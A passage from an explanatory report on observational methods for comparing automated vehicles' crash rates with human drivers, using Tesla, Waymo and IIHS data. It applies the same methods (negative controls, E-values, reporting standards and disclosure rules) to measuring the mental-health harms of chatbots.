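The main comparisons of automated cars with human drivers are observational, but they are more developed than those for any other deployed AI. The cars record how far they travel, and since 2021 NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, has required companies to report crashes that involve automation. Investigators can therefore calculate crashes per mile. Most of the dispute is about which human-driven miles to use for comparison.

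Tesla sells driver assistance systems, which steer and brake while a human watches the road and stays ready to take over. The first was Autopilot, and the current one is Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. Waymo runs taxis with no human driver on board.

### Tesla's miles per crash

Teslarati (2026) reports Tesla figures showing that cars using FSD in North America had one major collision every 5.3 million miles over 12 months. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (2026) gives Tesla's figure for the US average as one every 660,000 miles. Tesla's own figures for manual driving suggest that FSD is not eight times as safe as the average American driver, even though its collision rate is about one-eighth of the US average.

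| Driving | Miles per major collision | Major collisions per million miles | Rate ratio for FSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla with FSD | 5.3 million | 0.19 | |
| Tesla driven manually, with active safety features | 2.2 million | 0.46 | 0.41 |
| Tesla driven manually, without them | 855,000 | 1.17 | 0.16 |
| US average | 660,000 | 1.52 | 0.12 |

Active safety features include automatic emergency braking, which works without FSD. Teslas with these features switched on crash 3.3 times less often than the average American car, even when a human does all the driving. FSD accounts for at most the remaining factor of 2.4.

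The car explains some of the gap. Koopman, in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, notes that according to Tesla, the US average is for cars more than 12 years old. Tesla owners may also be safer drivers than average because of their age, and they use automation mostly on fast roads, where there are fewer crashes per mile.

The definition of a crash can matter even more. For years Tesla counted only crashes that set off an airbag or another active restraint, which usually takes an impact at about 12 mph or more. *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data* (Goodall, 2023) uses a study that filmed about 3,500 American drivers in their own cars. They had 27 airbag crashes per 100 million miles, but 668 crashes that were severe or bad enough to report to the police. Comparing Tesla's airbag crashes with other drivers' crashes in the broader category would therefore show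 about a 25-fold difference even if both groups crashed equally often.

Goodall also worked out how much of Autopilot's apparent benefit came from road type. Between July 2018 and March 2021, Teslas on Autopilot had 43% fewer crashes per mile than Teslas with only active safety features. But 93% of Autopilot miles were on roads with speed limits of 55 mph or more, compared with about 30% of the other miles, and the filmed drivers crashed 2.01 times as often per mile off freeways as on them. If *f* is the crash rate on fast roads and Autopilot has no effect, the two rates should be

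Autopilot: 0.93*f* + 0.07 × 2.01*f* = 1.07*f*

Active safety only: 0.30*f* + 0.70 × 2.01*f* = 1.71*f*

The ratio is 0.63, so the mix of roads alone would give Autopilot 37% fewer crashes. The observed ratio was 0.57. Dividing that by 0.63 gives 0.91, so the remaining reduction is about 9%. Goodall calculated a 10% reduction. He could not compare Teslas directly with the general public because Tesla's crash threshold was too unclear, but he estimated that adjusting for owners' ages would raise Tesla's reported crash rates by 11%.

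These estimates are for an older product. Tesla's *Article 39*, written to support the company's requests for regulatory exemptions, compares FSD with manually driven Teslas that have active safety features, separately for each class of road. It reports 40% to 69% fewer major collisions with FSD. This comparison accounts for vehicle age and much of the difference in roads, so it is far better evidence than a comparison with the US average. It still can't separate the effect of the software from that of the person supervising it. Drivers also decide when to switch FSD on, and if they tend to drive manually in heavy rain or at awkward junctions, the manual miles will be harder.

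Tesla's comparison rates have also changed without a full explanation. In January 2023, the company revised its past reports and merged manual driving with and without active safety features into one category. The merged rate should lie between the two original rates, and close to the lower one, because automatic emergency braking turns on at the start of every drive. *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates* (Goodall, 2024) found that the merged rate was higher than both original rates in 8 of 11 quarters. In the original figures for the first quarter of 2021, Autopilot's crash rate was 51% lower than that of manual driving with active safety features. In the revised figures, it was 79% lower than that of all manual driving, mostly because the comparison rate doubled from 48.8 to 101.6 crashes per 100 million miles. Goodall could not determine the reason, but suggests that some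 crashes with active safety features may be missing.

### How Waymo builds a human benchmark

Waymo's comparison is easier to check because nobody in the car shares the driving, and the company publishes its mileage. Waymo says its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The comparison also requires an estimate of how often human drivers would have crashed over the same miles.

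The two sets of crash data use very different definitions of a crash. NHTSA's order originally covered any contact that caused property damage, however slight, and in 41% of Waymo's reported collisions the impact changed the vehicles' speed by less than 1 mph. Human crash data come from police reports, which usually leave out such minor collisions. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) lists 372 crashes on public roads involving driverless Waymos between July 2021 and December 2024. Over about 50 million miles, that is 7.4 per million miles, compared with 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles for human drivers. Dividing the first rate by the second would suggest that Waymo's cars crash 1.8 times as often as human drivers.

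Waymo avoids most of this problem by comparing only crashes that analysts can identify reliably in both kinds of data: those that caused any injury, caused a serious injury or death, or set off an airbag. It sorts them into 11 types, such as collisions at intersections, so that analysts can compare crashes of the same type.

The benchmark also has to count crashed vehicles instead of crashes. Suppose two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. There was one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each driver had a crash after 100. An operator's rate counts every crash that its own cars are in, so the matching human figure is one per 100 miles. In 2022, US police reports covered 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles over 3.2 trillion miles. That is 1.9 crashes or 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, so using the first rate as the benchmark would make an automated car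 look almost twice as dangerous as it is.

The human figures cover passenger vehicles in the counties where Waymo operates. They leave out freeways, where Waymo has driven too little for a useful comparison. *Benchmarks for retrospective automated driving system crash rate analysis* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues) derived the original rates from police reports. Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues (2025) have since published separate freeway benchmarks for later use.

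Crash rates also vary within a county, and taxis spend more time than most cars in busy districts. Waymo therefore uses a method that its researcher Chen developed with colleagues. It divides each area into small cells and weights each cell's human crash rate by Waymo's mileage there. Suppose people have 6 injury crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and do 20% of their driving downtown. Their average is 2.8. If they did 80% of their driving downtown, as a taxi fleet might, their average would be 5.2. A fleet with that mix and a rate of 3 would be slightly above the unadjusted human average but 42% below the adjusted one. The method can't adjust for time of day, because the human mileage figures are annual averages.

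The last adjustment is for unreported crashes. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police, so Waymo divides the police-reported injury rate by 0.68. It does not adjust the rates for airbag crashes or serious injuries, because it has no suitable estimate.

### The calculation by hand

The published mileage and benchmarks are enough to reproduce Waymo's main result as an observed-to-expected ratio, with miles in place of person-time.

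| Area | Million miles | Human injury crashes per million miles | Expected | Observed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 1.95 | 180 | 52 | 0.29 |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 6.71 | 553 | 55 | 0.10 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 2.49 | 167 | 58 | 0.35 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 3.25 | 68 | 11 | 0.16 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 6.44 | 56 | 7 | 0.13 |
| Total | 271.3 | 3.77 | 1,024 | 183 | 0.18 |

The observed numbers are derived from Waymo's published rates. Its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than expected, or 841 fewer. Removing the under-reporting correction means multiplying the benchmark by 0.68, which lowers it from 3.77 to 2.56 per million miles. The expected number of crashes drops from 1,024 to 696, and the ratio of observed to expected crashes rises from 0.18 to 0.26. The reduction is then 74% instead of 82%, a difference that matters but doesn't change the conclusion.

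The choice of city affects the result more. Applying Phoenix's rate to every mile would give 529 expected crashes and a ratio of 0.35, while applying San Francisco's would give 1,820 and 0.10. San Francisco also accounts for more than half of the expected crashes, so an error in its benchmark would affect the total more than an error in any other.

The results for other kinds of crash are similar or better. The Poisson intervals below don't allow for errors in the benchmark.

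| Outcome | Expected | Observed | Ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 0.18 | 0.15 to 0.21 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 0.18 | 0.15 to 0.23 |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo | 287 | 13 | 0.05 | 0.02 to 0.08 |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 0.05 | 0.01 to 0.15 |

The benefit varies by crash type. Waymo's cars were in 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected from the benchmark, and in 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, compared with 169 expected. Front-to-rear crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes but only a sixth of the expected ones, even though Waymo has about half as many of them per mile as human drivers do. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types across every US operator without using mileage, so it can show where an automated car's weaknesses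 are but not how often it crashes.

Early results based on few miles need more caution. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues reported in *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks* a rate of 0.41 injury crashes per million miles after 7.14 million miles. That rate came from three crashes, which is compatible with any underlying rate from about 0.1 to 1.2 per million miles, so the current rate of 0.67 doesn't show that safety has declined.

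### An independent estimate

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger work at or with the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that car insurers fund. Waymo scales up the human figures to allow for unreported crashes, but Teoh and colleagues scaled down the automated ones. They read the description of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had not carried expensive sensors and a company's name. Only 22% of 736 crashes across all operators passed this test, even though the researchers counted every "maybe" as a yes.

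For driverless Waymos, 64 of the 372 crashes remained, or 1.28 per million miles. That is 0.32 times the rate for human drivers (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.40). For crashes known to have caused an injury, the ratio was 0.19 (0.11 to 0.32), almost the same as Waymo's own result. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did and were rear-ended 40% less often, though the confidence interval for the second rate ratio just includes 1.

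Without the correction for unreported crashes, Waymo's benchmarks for Phoenix and Los Angeles are within about 3% of the human injury-crash rates that Teoh and colleagues calculated. The gap is much larger in San Francisco, where Waymo's benchmark is 4.56 per million miles and Teoh and colleagues' rate is 1.27. They used the whole urban area, including Oakland and the suburbs, while Waymo weights its benchmark towards the streets its taxis use. Waymo's benchmark is closer to the conditions its cars faced, but its large advantage over human drivers in San Francisco depends heavily on that weighting.

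If we use the lower San Francisco rate in the hand calculation and drop the under-reporting correction everywhere, the expected number of injury crashes falls to about 425 and the ratio becomes 0.43. These assumptions are probably too harsh on Waymo, but even under them its cars would have fewer than half as many injury crashes as human drivers.

### Disputes over the result

Waymo supplies both the data and the main analysis, and critics can fairly object to that. Outsiders can check much of it, because the crash reports are public and anyone can download Waymo's mileage for each cell. Hiding a serious crash would also risk action by NHTSA. But NHTSA relies on companies to report truthfully. It reached a consent order with Cruise, a rival robotaxi company, after Cruise failed to fully report a crash in which its car dragged a pedestrian. Even the IIHS estimate uses Waymo's mileage, since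 no national rule requires operators to disclose it. If the true mileage were 10% lower than stated, every Waymo crash rate would be 11% higher, which is too small a change to explain a ratio of 0.18.

Waymo also leaves out of the comparison crashes in which nothing touched its vehicle, because police data leave out uninvolved vehicles too. If a Waymo taxi braked oddly and two cars behind it collided with each other, the crash would not count.

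Deaths are too rare for a useful comparison. In the areas that Teoh and colleagues studied, human drivers were in about 0.022 fatal crashes per million miles. At that rate, Waymo's 271.3 million miles would have produced about six fatal crashes. If Waymo's true rate were half the human rate, we would expect about three, but six could easily occur by chance. Investigators would need roughly 1.2 billion miles to have an 80% chance of detecting a halving. Waymo includes deaths in its category of serious injury or worse, where the reduction is large, but serious and fatal crashes may have different causes.

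Empty taxis make the injury figures look better too. Nobody was inside 31 of the 64 Waymos in the IIHS analysis, whereas a human-driven car always has at least one person who could get hurt. Of the crashes involving empty Waymos, 81% caused only property damage, compared with 55% of those involving occupied ones. Waymo replies that its injury counts include people outside the car, and that airbags deploy even in empty cars. Its reduction in airbag crashes is also 82%, so empty seats probably explain only a small part of the result. Having fewer people at risk may also be a real benefit, unless empty taxis add a lot of traffic.

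The hardest disagreement is over which human drivers to use as the benchmark. *Potential Crash Rate Benchmarks for Automated Vehicles* (Goodall, 2021) notes that the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, so an automated car could match it and still be less safe than a sober, attentive driver. A passenger choosing between a robotaxi and a careful friend needs a stricter benchmark than a city deciding whether robotaxis will reduce injuries. Waymo uses the average because it wants to measure the change from existing traffic, and because nobody knows how many miles people drive sober and attentive.

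A benchmark of newer cars is easier to construct. Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re compared liability insurance claims over 25.3 million driverless miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for all human-driven vehicles. Compared with the latest generation of vehicles, the reductions were 86% and 90%. Newer cars therefore had roughly 14% fewer property claims and 20% fewer injury claims than the average, which makes them a slightly tougher benchmark.

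Comparing Waymo's cars with sober, attentive drivers requires assuming a crash rate for those drivers. If they had half the average rate of injury crashes, Waymo's ratio would rise from 0.18 to 0.36. If one also used the lower San Francisco rate and didn't correct for unreported crashes, it would rise to 0.86, with an interval from 0.74 to about 1.00. There is therefore strong evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than the existing mix of drivers, but weaker evidence that they have fewer than careful drivers, which depends on how much safer careful drivers are.

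### The RAVE checklist and other operators

Researchers from Waymo, Cruise, IIHS, Swiss Re and several universities agreed on rules for comparisons of this kind. Their *RAVE Checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2024) makes 15 recommendations. RAVE stands for Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation.

| Aim | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Quality and validity | Match the two sets of data on crashes and exposure; where bias remains, test its effect or understate the system's safety; prefer outcomes that are directly measurable; transform the data where that overcomes a limitation; quantify uncertainty |
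| Transparency | Cite every data source; describe both datasets; describe the deployment; document each decision; state the limitations |
| Interpretation | Build on earlier research; ask a specific question; keep conclusions within what the design supports; take care when extending results from minor crashes to severe ones; report crashes per mile |

The last recommendation is not to use miles per crash, the measure Tesla publishes. Suppose one system goes 1 million miles between crashes where human drivers go 750,000, and another goes 500,000 where human drivers go 250,000. Both gain 250,000 miles, but the first cuts the crash rate by 25% and the second by 50%.

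Companies that develop automated cars helped write the checklist, and Waymo says its own research complies with it. The checklist is still useful to critics, as news coverage of Tesla's robotaxis shows. Fortune (2026) reported 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles in Austin. Using Tesla's figure of one minor collision every 229,000 miles, it calculated that human drivers would have had roughly four crashes over that distance. It also used a figure of one crash every 500,000 miles, which it attributed to NHTSA. That lowered the expected number to 1.6, and Fortune concluded that the robotaxis crashed at eight times the human rate.

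The second benchmark probably counts crashes instead of crashed vehicles, since 500,000 miles is close to the national figure for miles per crash. At 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, human drivers would have about 2.6 crashes in 800,000 miles, and the ratio would be 5.3. The robotaxi count may also include scrapes that no human driver would report. If only 22% of the 14 were serious enough, as in the IIHS sample, about three would remain, too few to distinguish from 2.6. That share is probably too low for Tesla, because NHTSA raised its reporting threshold in June 2025. The figures are a reason to investigate Tesla's robotaxis, but they don't establish a ratio of eight or even four.

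*Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) compared Waymo's and Cruise's crash rates in San Francisco with those of human Uber drivers, an active comparator that does the same job on the same streets. Waymo's crash rate was lower than the human drivers' over about 1 million driverless miles, while Cruise's was much higher than theirs over about 750,000. A single rate for "robotaxis" would not have accurately described either company. Cruise took its driverless cars off the road in October 2023.

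For most other operators, crash counts are public but mileage is not. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* lists 50 reportable crashes for Cruise, 10 for Zoox, and 10 for all remaining companies, including crashes under human supervision. Zoox may have had fewer crashes than Waymo, which had 89, because it is safer or because it drove much less. Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to require every operator to report its mileage by month and place, with supervised and driverless miles counted separately.

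### From cars to chatbots

Some of this method would work for chatbots with few changes. Developers could publish hours of use for each model version, as Waymo publishes miles driven in each place. Analysts could calculate a result with and without each uncertain correction. A regulator could require every company to report specified events, so that outsiders could repeat the analysis.

The numerator is much harder to obtain for chatbots than for cars. A car's sensors record the impact when it crashes. A chatbot user may attempt suicide or become psychotic days after the last conversation, and the company may never find out. Investigators would have to link accounts to medical and death records. They would also have to decide how long after a conversation a case still counts, which is rarely an issue with collisions.

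An hour of chatting is also a less uniform exposure than a mile of driving. Waymo can look up how often people crash on the streets its taxis use, but nobody has measured how often people come to harm after spending an hour discussing a breakup with a friend or searching the web about it. An analyst therefore can't reweight a human benchmark to match what a chatbot's users talk about.

Chatbots differ most from automated taxis in how much the user's own vulnerability affects the outcome. Depression strongly affects a chatbot user's chance of a suicide attempt, but hardly matters to whether a Waymo passenger's taxi hits another car. Tesla drivers are a closer parallel to chatbot users, because they decide when to use FSD and remain partly responsible for the outcome. Adjusting for road type alone reduced Autopilot's apparent benefit from 43% to 10%. Chatbot researchers would have to adjust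 for loneliness, past illness and current distress, which they measure far less accurately than analysts measure roads.

Waymo's advantage is also large enough that substantial errors would not reverse it, but similar errors could reverse the apparent effect of a chatbot. Correcting for unreported crashes lowered Waymo's ratio from 0.26 to 0.18, and both figures are well below 1. If a chatbot's users had an uncorrected ratio of 1.3, the same correction would lower it to 0.88, turning an apparent 30% increase in harm into a 12% decrease.

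## Testing the comparison and reporting the result

Modest errors can reverse a chatbot's apparent effect, so investigators should test a rate ratio before relying on it. They can start by repeating the analysis with an outcome the chatbot shouldn't affect, such as appendicitis. If the chatbot's users also have more appendicitis than the comparison group, the two groups probably differ in some way the investigators missed.

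### Negative controls

Epidemiologists call an outcome or exposure used like this a *negative control*. *Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) credits a 2010 paper by Lipsitch and colleagues with popularising the term in epidemiology. Under Lipsitch's definition, the exposure must not cause the negative control outcome, and the biases that could distort the main result must affect it too.

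Suppose investigators compare hospital records for 100,000 chatbot users and 100,000 non-users over a year.

| Recorded cases | Users | Non-users | Ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First psychotic episode | 60 | 30 | 2.0 | 1.3 to 3.1 |
| Appendicitis | 150 | 100 | 1.5 | 1.2 to 1.9 |

Talking to an AI can't cause appendicitis, so the investigators look for an error. They discover that they had hospital records for every user but for only two thirds of non-users, whose contact details were less reliable. With complete records, non-users have 150 cases of appendicitis and 45 psychotic episodes. The ratio for psychosis drops from 2.0 to 1.3, with an interval from 0.9 to 2.0.

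The appendicitis comparison exposed the missing records because they affected the counts of both illnesses. It would not have shown that users were more depressed to begin with, since depression has little to do with appendicitis. To check for that, the investigators could count psychiatric admissions in the year before anyone used the chatbot. If future users already had 1.8 times as many admissions as the others, the chatbot can't have caused that difference.

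Even appendicitis might fail the first condition if the chatbot told people with stomach pain to see a doctor, and hospitals then recorded mild cases they would otherwise have missed. *Relative Effectiveness of the MF59®‐Adjuvanted Influenza Vaccine*, which compared flu vaccines in 4.3 million people, faced a similar problem. It added appendicitis and six other conditions as negative controls after evidence emerged that flu may raise the risk of injury. If it does, a better flu vaccine could also prevent injuries, which would make injuries a poor negative control.

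Investigators can also replace the exposure. *Quantifying and Adjusting for Confounding From Health-Seeking Behavior and Health Care Access* tested whether flu vaccination appeared to prevent COVID-19 before COVID vaccines were available. Any apparent protection would suggest that people who get vaccinated differ from those who don't.

For chatbots, the replacement could be using AI only for spreadsheets. If people who used it this way also had 1.6 times the psychosis rate of non-users, people who take up AI would probably differ from other people in some hidden way. But people who start with practical tasks may move on to personal topics. Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health*, describes interviews with nine people who had gone through delusional spirals with chatbots. More than half had first used them for practical work. Investigators could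 count only people who never moved on to personal topics, but that would exclude anyone whose practical use had led to personal use and then to harm.

Failing the test is stronger evidence of bias than passing it is of no bias. With 12 cases of appendicitis among users and 10 among non-users, the ratio would be 1.2 and its interval 0.5 to 2.8, so a 1.5-fold bias could easily go unnoticed. Opposite biases can also cancel out. Failing the test doesn't show which bias is responsible. Penning de Vries and Groenwold (2023), in *Negative controls*, point out that measurement error, like confounding, can produce a spurious association.

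Investigators therefore need to say which bias they are looking for and why the negative control should share it. Bots and colleagues cite a review of 184 papers that used negative controls. Of those papers, 43.5% did not name the type of bias, and only 4.3% explained why the control should share it.

A large set of negative controls can show how far a method typically errs. Li and colleagues used 93 such outcomes to do this for vaccines. If 8 of 50 illnesses unrelated to chatbot use had ratios of 1.5 or more among chatbot users, a ratio of 1.5 for psychosis would be unremarkable.

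### How strong a hidden difference would have to be

Ding and VanderWeele (2015), in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*, worked out the largest ratio that an unmeasured confounding trait could produce if the AI had no effect. If the trait is *a* times as common among users and multiplies risk by *b*, this maximum, the *bounding factor*, is

*B* = (*a* × *b*) / (*a* + *b* − 1)

A trait that triples risk and is twice as common among users as among non-users can produce a ratio of up to (2 × 3)/(2 + 3 − 1) = 1.5. The ratio reaches that maximum when all users and half of non-users have the trait, because users then average three times the basic risk and non-users average two times. If only 20% of users and 10% of non-users have the trait, the averages are 1.4 and 1.2 times the basic risk, and the ratio is 1.17.

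Dividing an observed ratio by *B* gives the smallest true ratio compatible with such a trait. Ding and VanderWeele give an example with an observed ratio of 2.1 (interval 1.4 to 3.1). If a trait doubles risk and is twice as common among the exposed, the bounding factor is 1.33, so the true ratio is at least 1.58 (1.05 to 2.33). If those two ratios are instead 2.5 and 3.5, the bounding factor is 1.75 and the minimum drops to 1.20 (0.80 to 1.77), which chance could explain because the interval includes 1.

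In Buck and Maheux's survey, elevated psychosis risk was 1.8 times as common among people who used AI several times a day as among lighter users. Even if elevated risk multiplied the rate of psychotic episodes by ten, this difference would make the rate among heavy users at most 1.67 times the rate among lighter users. It couldn't fully explain a doubled rate if one were found. But among people at elevated risk, heavy users might also have had worse symptoms, which dividing people into only two risk groups would hide.

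Often nobody knows *a* or *b*. The *E-value* is the strength that both would need if they were equal and the trait were to explain the whole ratio. Setting *a* = *b* = *x* gives *x*²/(2*x* − 1) = RR, and the solution is

E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

For a ratio of 2, the E-value is 3.4. To explain the whole ratio, a hidden trait would have to be 3.4 times as common among users and multiply risk by 3.4, or be weaker in one respect and stronger in the other. For a ratio below 1, the analyst calculates the E-value from 1 divided by the ratio.

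An E-value is most useful when there is a specific suspected confounder to compare it with. *Causality or confounding?* describes a review in which women who took antidepressants had 1.41 times the risk of miscarriage, which gives an E-value of 2.17. Heavy drinking was linked to both antidepressant use and miscarriage by ratios above 2.17, so the reviewers concluded that alcohol could explain the result.

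The same arithmetic applies to claims that a product is no worse than an alternative, which *A sensitivity analysis for non-inferiority studies with non-randomised data* (2025) examines. Suppose a company claims that its chatbot raises the rate of a harm by no more than 20%, and a study finds a ratio of 0.95 with an upper limit of 1.10. If a hidden difference between users and non-users had lowered the ratio by a factor of 1.20/1.10, or 1.09, the study would no longer support the claim. A trait that multiplied risk by 1.4 and was 1.4 times as common among non-users could do that.

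### Criticisms of E-values

The E-value depends only on the observed ratio. A study that adjusted for depression, loneliness and past self-harm has the same E-value as one that adjusted for nothing, if both found a ratio of 2. Sjölander and Greenland (2022), in *Are E-values too optimistic or too pessimistic?*, argue that the E-value can therefore mislead in both directions.

A high E-value can be too reassuring because several weak traits may add up. Suppose five independent traits each double a person's risk, and each occurs in 60% of users and 40% of non-users. Each trait alone produces a risk ratio of only 1.14, but the five together produce 1.95, even though none of them comes close to a strength of 3.4.

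A low E-value can make a result look more vulnerable to confounding than it is. Sjölander and Greenland studied painkiller use and later psychiatric diagnoses in 288,253 Swedish cancer patients. The unadjusted ratio was 1.24, with an E-value of 1.79. Together, the 14 characteristics they had left out were far stronger than that, with values of 9.93 for *a* and 261 for *b*. Based on the bounding factor, the true ratio could have been as low as 0.13, but adjusting for all 14 characteristics lowered it only to 1.15, which they treated as the true value.

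Researchers also tend to use E-values to defend their results. Blum, Tan and Ioannidis (2020), in *Use of E-values for addressing confounding in observational studies*, found 87 papers that reported E-values, and only 14 of those papers concluded that confounding probably threatened any of their main findings. VanderWeele, who helped devise the measure, accepts some of the criticism. VanderWeele and Mathur (2020), in *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values*, set no cut-off for a good E-value. They recommend naming the likely confounders and also reporting an E-value for the end of the confidence interval nearer 1. Ding and VanderWeele's ratio of 2.1 has an E-value of 3.6, but the E-value for that end of its confidence interval is 2.1.

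Dropping E-values wouldn't solve the problem by itself. VanderWeele and Mathur note that 52 of 69 similar papers without E-values apparently didn't discuss unmeasured confounding. For chatbots, a bounding factor based on a named trait, with its strengths of association taken from surveys, would be more informative than an E-value alone. Both measures address only confounding, so neither would have revealed the missing hospital records.

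### Choosing comparisons in advance

Investigators should publish their choice of comparison groups, harms and adjustments before they see any outcomes. Suppose a company compares its users with three reasonable groups and gets ratios of 0.8, 1.1 and 1.6. The company could report only the 0.8, and a critic with the same data could report only the 1.6. A plan that named all three groups would make either omission obvious. The plan should also state what result would count as passing a negative control test. Investigators can still add analyses later if they label them as additions, as the flu vaccine researchers did.

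Pearce and Vandenbroucke (2023), in *Are Target Trial Emulations the Gold Standard for Observational Studies*, argue that researchers should draw causal conclusions from varied designs and populations instead of a single ideal study. *Long-term neurologic outcomes of COVID-19* compared infected people with others from the same period and with people from before the pandemic. Both comparisons showed more fatigue after infection, which served as a *positive control*, an effect that a sound method should detect. Neither showed a significant difference in three negative controls. Chatbots have few established effects to use as positive controls, but investigators could add simulated cases to the data, as Li and colleagues did.

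Agreement between comparisons is persuasive only if they are likely to be biased in different ways. Suppose a companion app's users have 2.0 times the crisis rate of the general population, 1.9 times that of coding assistant users and 1.8 times that of people who use chatbots for homework. All three groups are probably less lonely than the app's users, so all three ratios may be too high for the same reason. Ratios of 1.4 compared with members of support forums and 1.5 compared with the same users a year earlier would be better evidence of harm. Loneliness is less likely to distort the comparison with forum members, and lifelong traits can't explain a change in the same users.

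Disagreement between comparisons can help identify a bias. If the ratio is 2.5 compared with people who use the chatbot for practical tasks but 1.1 compared with equally distressed people who don't use it, distress probably explains most of the difference. But investigators should first check that the comparisons answer the same question.

### Warning signs

| Warning sign | Error it suggests |
|---|---|
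| Users also have more of an illness that AI can't cause | The groups or their records differ in a hidden way |
| The ratio is far below 1 | The two counts cover different events or places |
| The cases come from news reports and the expected number from hospital records | Investigators found cases differently in the two groups |
| Reports surge, but the events date from several years | Publicity stimulated reporting |
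| Users' risk was already rising before they started | Distress led to use, instead of the other way round |
| "Users" means people who stayed for months | People who came to harm had already left |
| The analyst adjusted for mood measured after use began | The adjustment may have removed part of the effect |
| Adjusting for a crude measure of past illness greatly lowers the ratio | A better measure might lower it further |
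| The rate per conversation fell as new kinds of users joined | Low-risk conversations diluted the rate |
| The database is huge and nearly every outcome is "significant" | Small systematic errors now outweigh chance |
| The authors report "no significant difference" without an interval | The study may have been too small to find one |

A warning sign doesn't prove that the result is wrong. Waymo's ratio for injury crashes, for example, stayed far below 1 after several checks.

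### What a report should state

Readers can't judge a ratio without knowing how the investigators produced it. The invented example below contains the minimum.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Question | Do adults aged 18 to 34 who start using a companion app have more hospital-treated self-harm within a year? |
| Alternative | Joining an online support forum |
| Denominator | 200,000 person-years in each group, including people who quit |
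| Ascertainment | The same hospital codes and dates for both groups, with records found for 95% of each |
| Comparison group | New forum members, matched on age, sex and earlier diagnoses |
| Cases | 520 among app users and 400 among forum members |
| Relative difference | Rate ratio 1.30 (95% interval 1.14 to 1.48) |
| Absolute difference | 60 more cases per 100,000 person-years (30 to 90) |
| Smallest effect the study could reliably find | An increase of 21%, with 80% probability |
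| Hidden difference needed | A trait 1.5 times as common among app users that multiplies risk by 1.5 could bring the lower limit to about 1 |

A researcher looking for a causal effect may care most about the relative difference, a 30% rise in the rate, while a health service needs to know the absolute difference, about 60 more patients a year for every 100,000 users. The smallest detectable effect matters most when a study finds no difference. If this study had found a ratio of 1.0, it would have been good evidence against a doubling of risk but weak evidence against a 10% increase.

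The report should also say who paid for the study, who controlled the data and whether outsiders can repeat the analysis.

### What developers would have to release

Investigators can't fill in most of that table for a commercial chatbot without the developer's help. They would need:

- the number of users and hours of use each week, by model version, country, age and sex
- how use is spread among people, so that a few heavy users don't disappear into an average
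- dates of first and last use, including for people who left
- the date of each release and how the company decided who got it
- the number of people and conversations that its software flagged, with the software's error rates and the date of any change to it
- a secure way to link accounts to medical and death records

Researchers currently rely on the stories and messages people give them. Mills Rodrigo reports that the Human Line Project has collected almost 450 stories, and that one team analysed nearly 400,000 messages from just 19 people.

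### What the rules require

California's SB 243, a law on companion chatbots, comes closest to requiring companies to publish figures. *Business and Professions Code section 22603* requires them to report each year, starting in July 2027, how many times they referred users to crisis services in the previous calendar year. They must also describe their procedures for handling users' suicidal thoughts. The state's Office of Suicide Prevention will post data from the reports online.

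A referral count can't show which chatbot is safer. Suppose two chatbots each have a million users, 2,000 of whom are in crisis. The first detects all 2,000 and refers each five times, making 10,000 referrals. The second detects half and refers each once, making 1,000. The more careful company reports ten times as many referrals. The count also rises with the number of users, and companies can't include user numbers because the law limits the report to the items it lists.

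An earlier draft, reproduced by the legislation tracker LegiPlex, would have required companies to report different figures: how often they detected suicidal thoughts and how often the chatbot itself raised the subject. A California Assembly committee analysis also describes regular audits by third parties. The number of times a chatbot raised suicide would have been a better measure of its behaviour than the number of referrals, though it too would have needed a denominator. The final law requires "evidence-based methods" for measuring suicidal thoughts but gives no guidance on which methods are suitable, according to Daily Journal's *SB 243 new safety rules for AI companion chatbots*.

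In September 2026 California also enacted SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after a 16-year-old who died by suicide. *California Made Chatbot Safety Auditable* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that companies will have to assess the risks to children before releasing new chatbots. These assessments can identify dangers but can't count the people harmed after release. The same package of laws limits children's chatbot sessions, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026). Researchers could study the effect of these limits in the same way as Character.AI's restrictions on under-18s.

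The European Union's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to monitor them after release, and a code of practice sets similar duties for general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. Mengesha and colleagues point out that neither specifies how to analyse the data. One company could count complaints while another counted flagged conversations, so nobody could compare their results. Developers must report serious incidents to national authorities or the EU's AI Office, but these bodies have no duty to combine or publish the reports. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which applies from 2027, cover only catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control over AI.

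### Privacy and commercial objections

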